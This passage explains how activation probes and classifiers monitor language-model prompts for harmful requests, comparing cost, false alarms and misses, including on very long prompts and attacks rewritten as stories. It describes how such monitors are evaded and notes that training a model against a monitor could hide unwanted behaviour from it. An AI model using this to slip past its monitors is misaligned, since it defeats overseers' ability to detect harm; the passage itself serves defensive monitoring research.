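Suppose a probe uses 0.1% as much compute as the primary network, and a classifier uses as much as the primary network. If the probe reads every prompt and passes 5% of them to the classifier, monitoring takes 5.1% of the primary network's compute, instead of the 100% needed to run the classifier on every prompt. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that combining a probe with a classifier in this way could cut the classifier's compute more than tenfold with little loss of accuracy. Kramár and colleagues had their probe pass 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the combination had a lower error than either alone, although the uncertainty was large.

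False alarms matter because almost all traffic is harmless. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected flagged 0.7% of short, ordinary prompts. Refusing all of these would annoy many users, but a second classifier can check them with little extra computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic system in which a linear probe screens everything, and a combination of a probe and a separate classifier checks what it flags. In a trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of conversations, compared with a published 0.38% for an earlier system. It used less than a fortieth of the computation needed to run a single large classifier on everything.

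### Long prompts and disguised requests

Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes on short prompts and then tested them on prompts of up to about a million tokens. The table shows how often each monitor made mistakes. The last column counts attack requests that a language model had rewritten as stories.

| Monitor | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Rewritten attacks missed |
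|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 47.6% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 14.2% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 43.4% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 35.5% |
| Selected probe | 3.0% | 1.2% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 6.1% | 0.7% | 20.7% |

The linear probe in the top row fails on long attacks because it averages over the whole prompt. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, a harmful request of 50 tokens makes up less than 0.01% of the average. The version below it has a moving average, which Cunningham, Peng and colleagues had used for the same reason. If $s_t$ is the probe's score at token $t$, the moving average is

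$$e_t = 0.5\,s_t + 0.5\,e_{t-1}$$

and the monitor reports its highest value. After a long stretch of zeros, three tokens that score 1 are enough to raise it to 0.875. But a harmless prompt of a million tokens offers many chances for a few high scores in a row, so false alarms become common.

An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token, but it missed most long attacks after training on short prompts. Training on long prompts solved this but was 22 times as expensive. The selected probe was trained only on short prompts. It takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and outputs the highest one, which kept both false positives and false negatives low on long prompts.

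It did not help with the rewritten attacks, and no monitor was best on every kind of input. The selected probe missed 42.5% of those attacks, twice as many as Gemini 2.5 Flash. The moving-average probe caught more of them, but it also flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security.

According to the paper's overview, its probes perform better than language models at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. In the detailed results, however, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a slightly lower overall error (2.04%) than the selected probe (2.64%). Overall error weights a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, so a developer more concerned about missed attacks might rank the monitors differently.

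Fixed test sets also can't measure how well a monitor works against people who adapt to it. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues did not test this, and Kramár and colleagues say that their methods do little to stop such attackers. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues ran an adversarial test of their combined system, and in more than 1,700 hours nobody found a single method that got detailed answers to all eight forbidden questions. The attackers in these tests could change only the prompt. If a developer trained the primary network to avoid a monitor's alarms, the relationship the monitor had learned between activations and labels would no longer hold. A low score could then mean either that the unwanted behaviour had stopped or that the primary network now represented it in a way the monitor couldn't detect.
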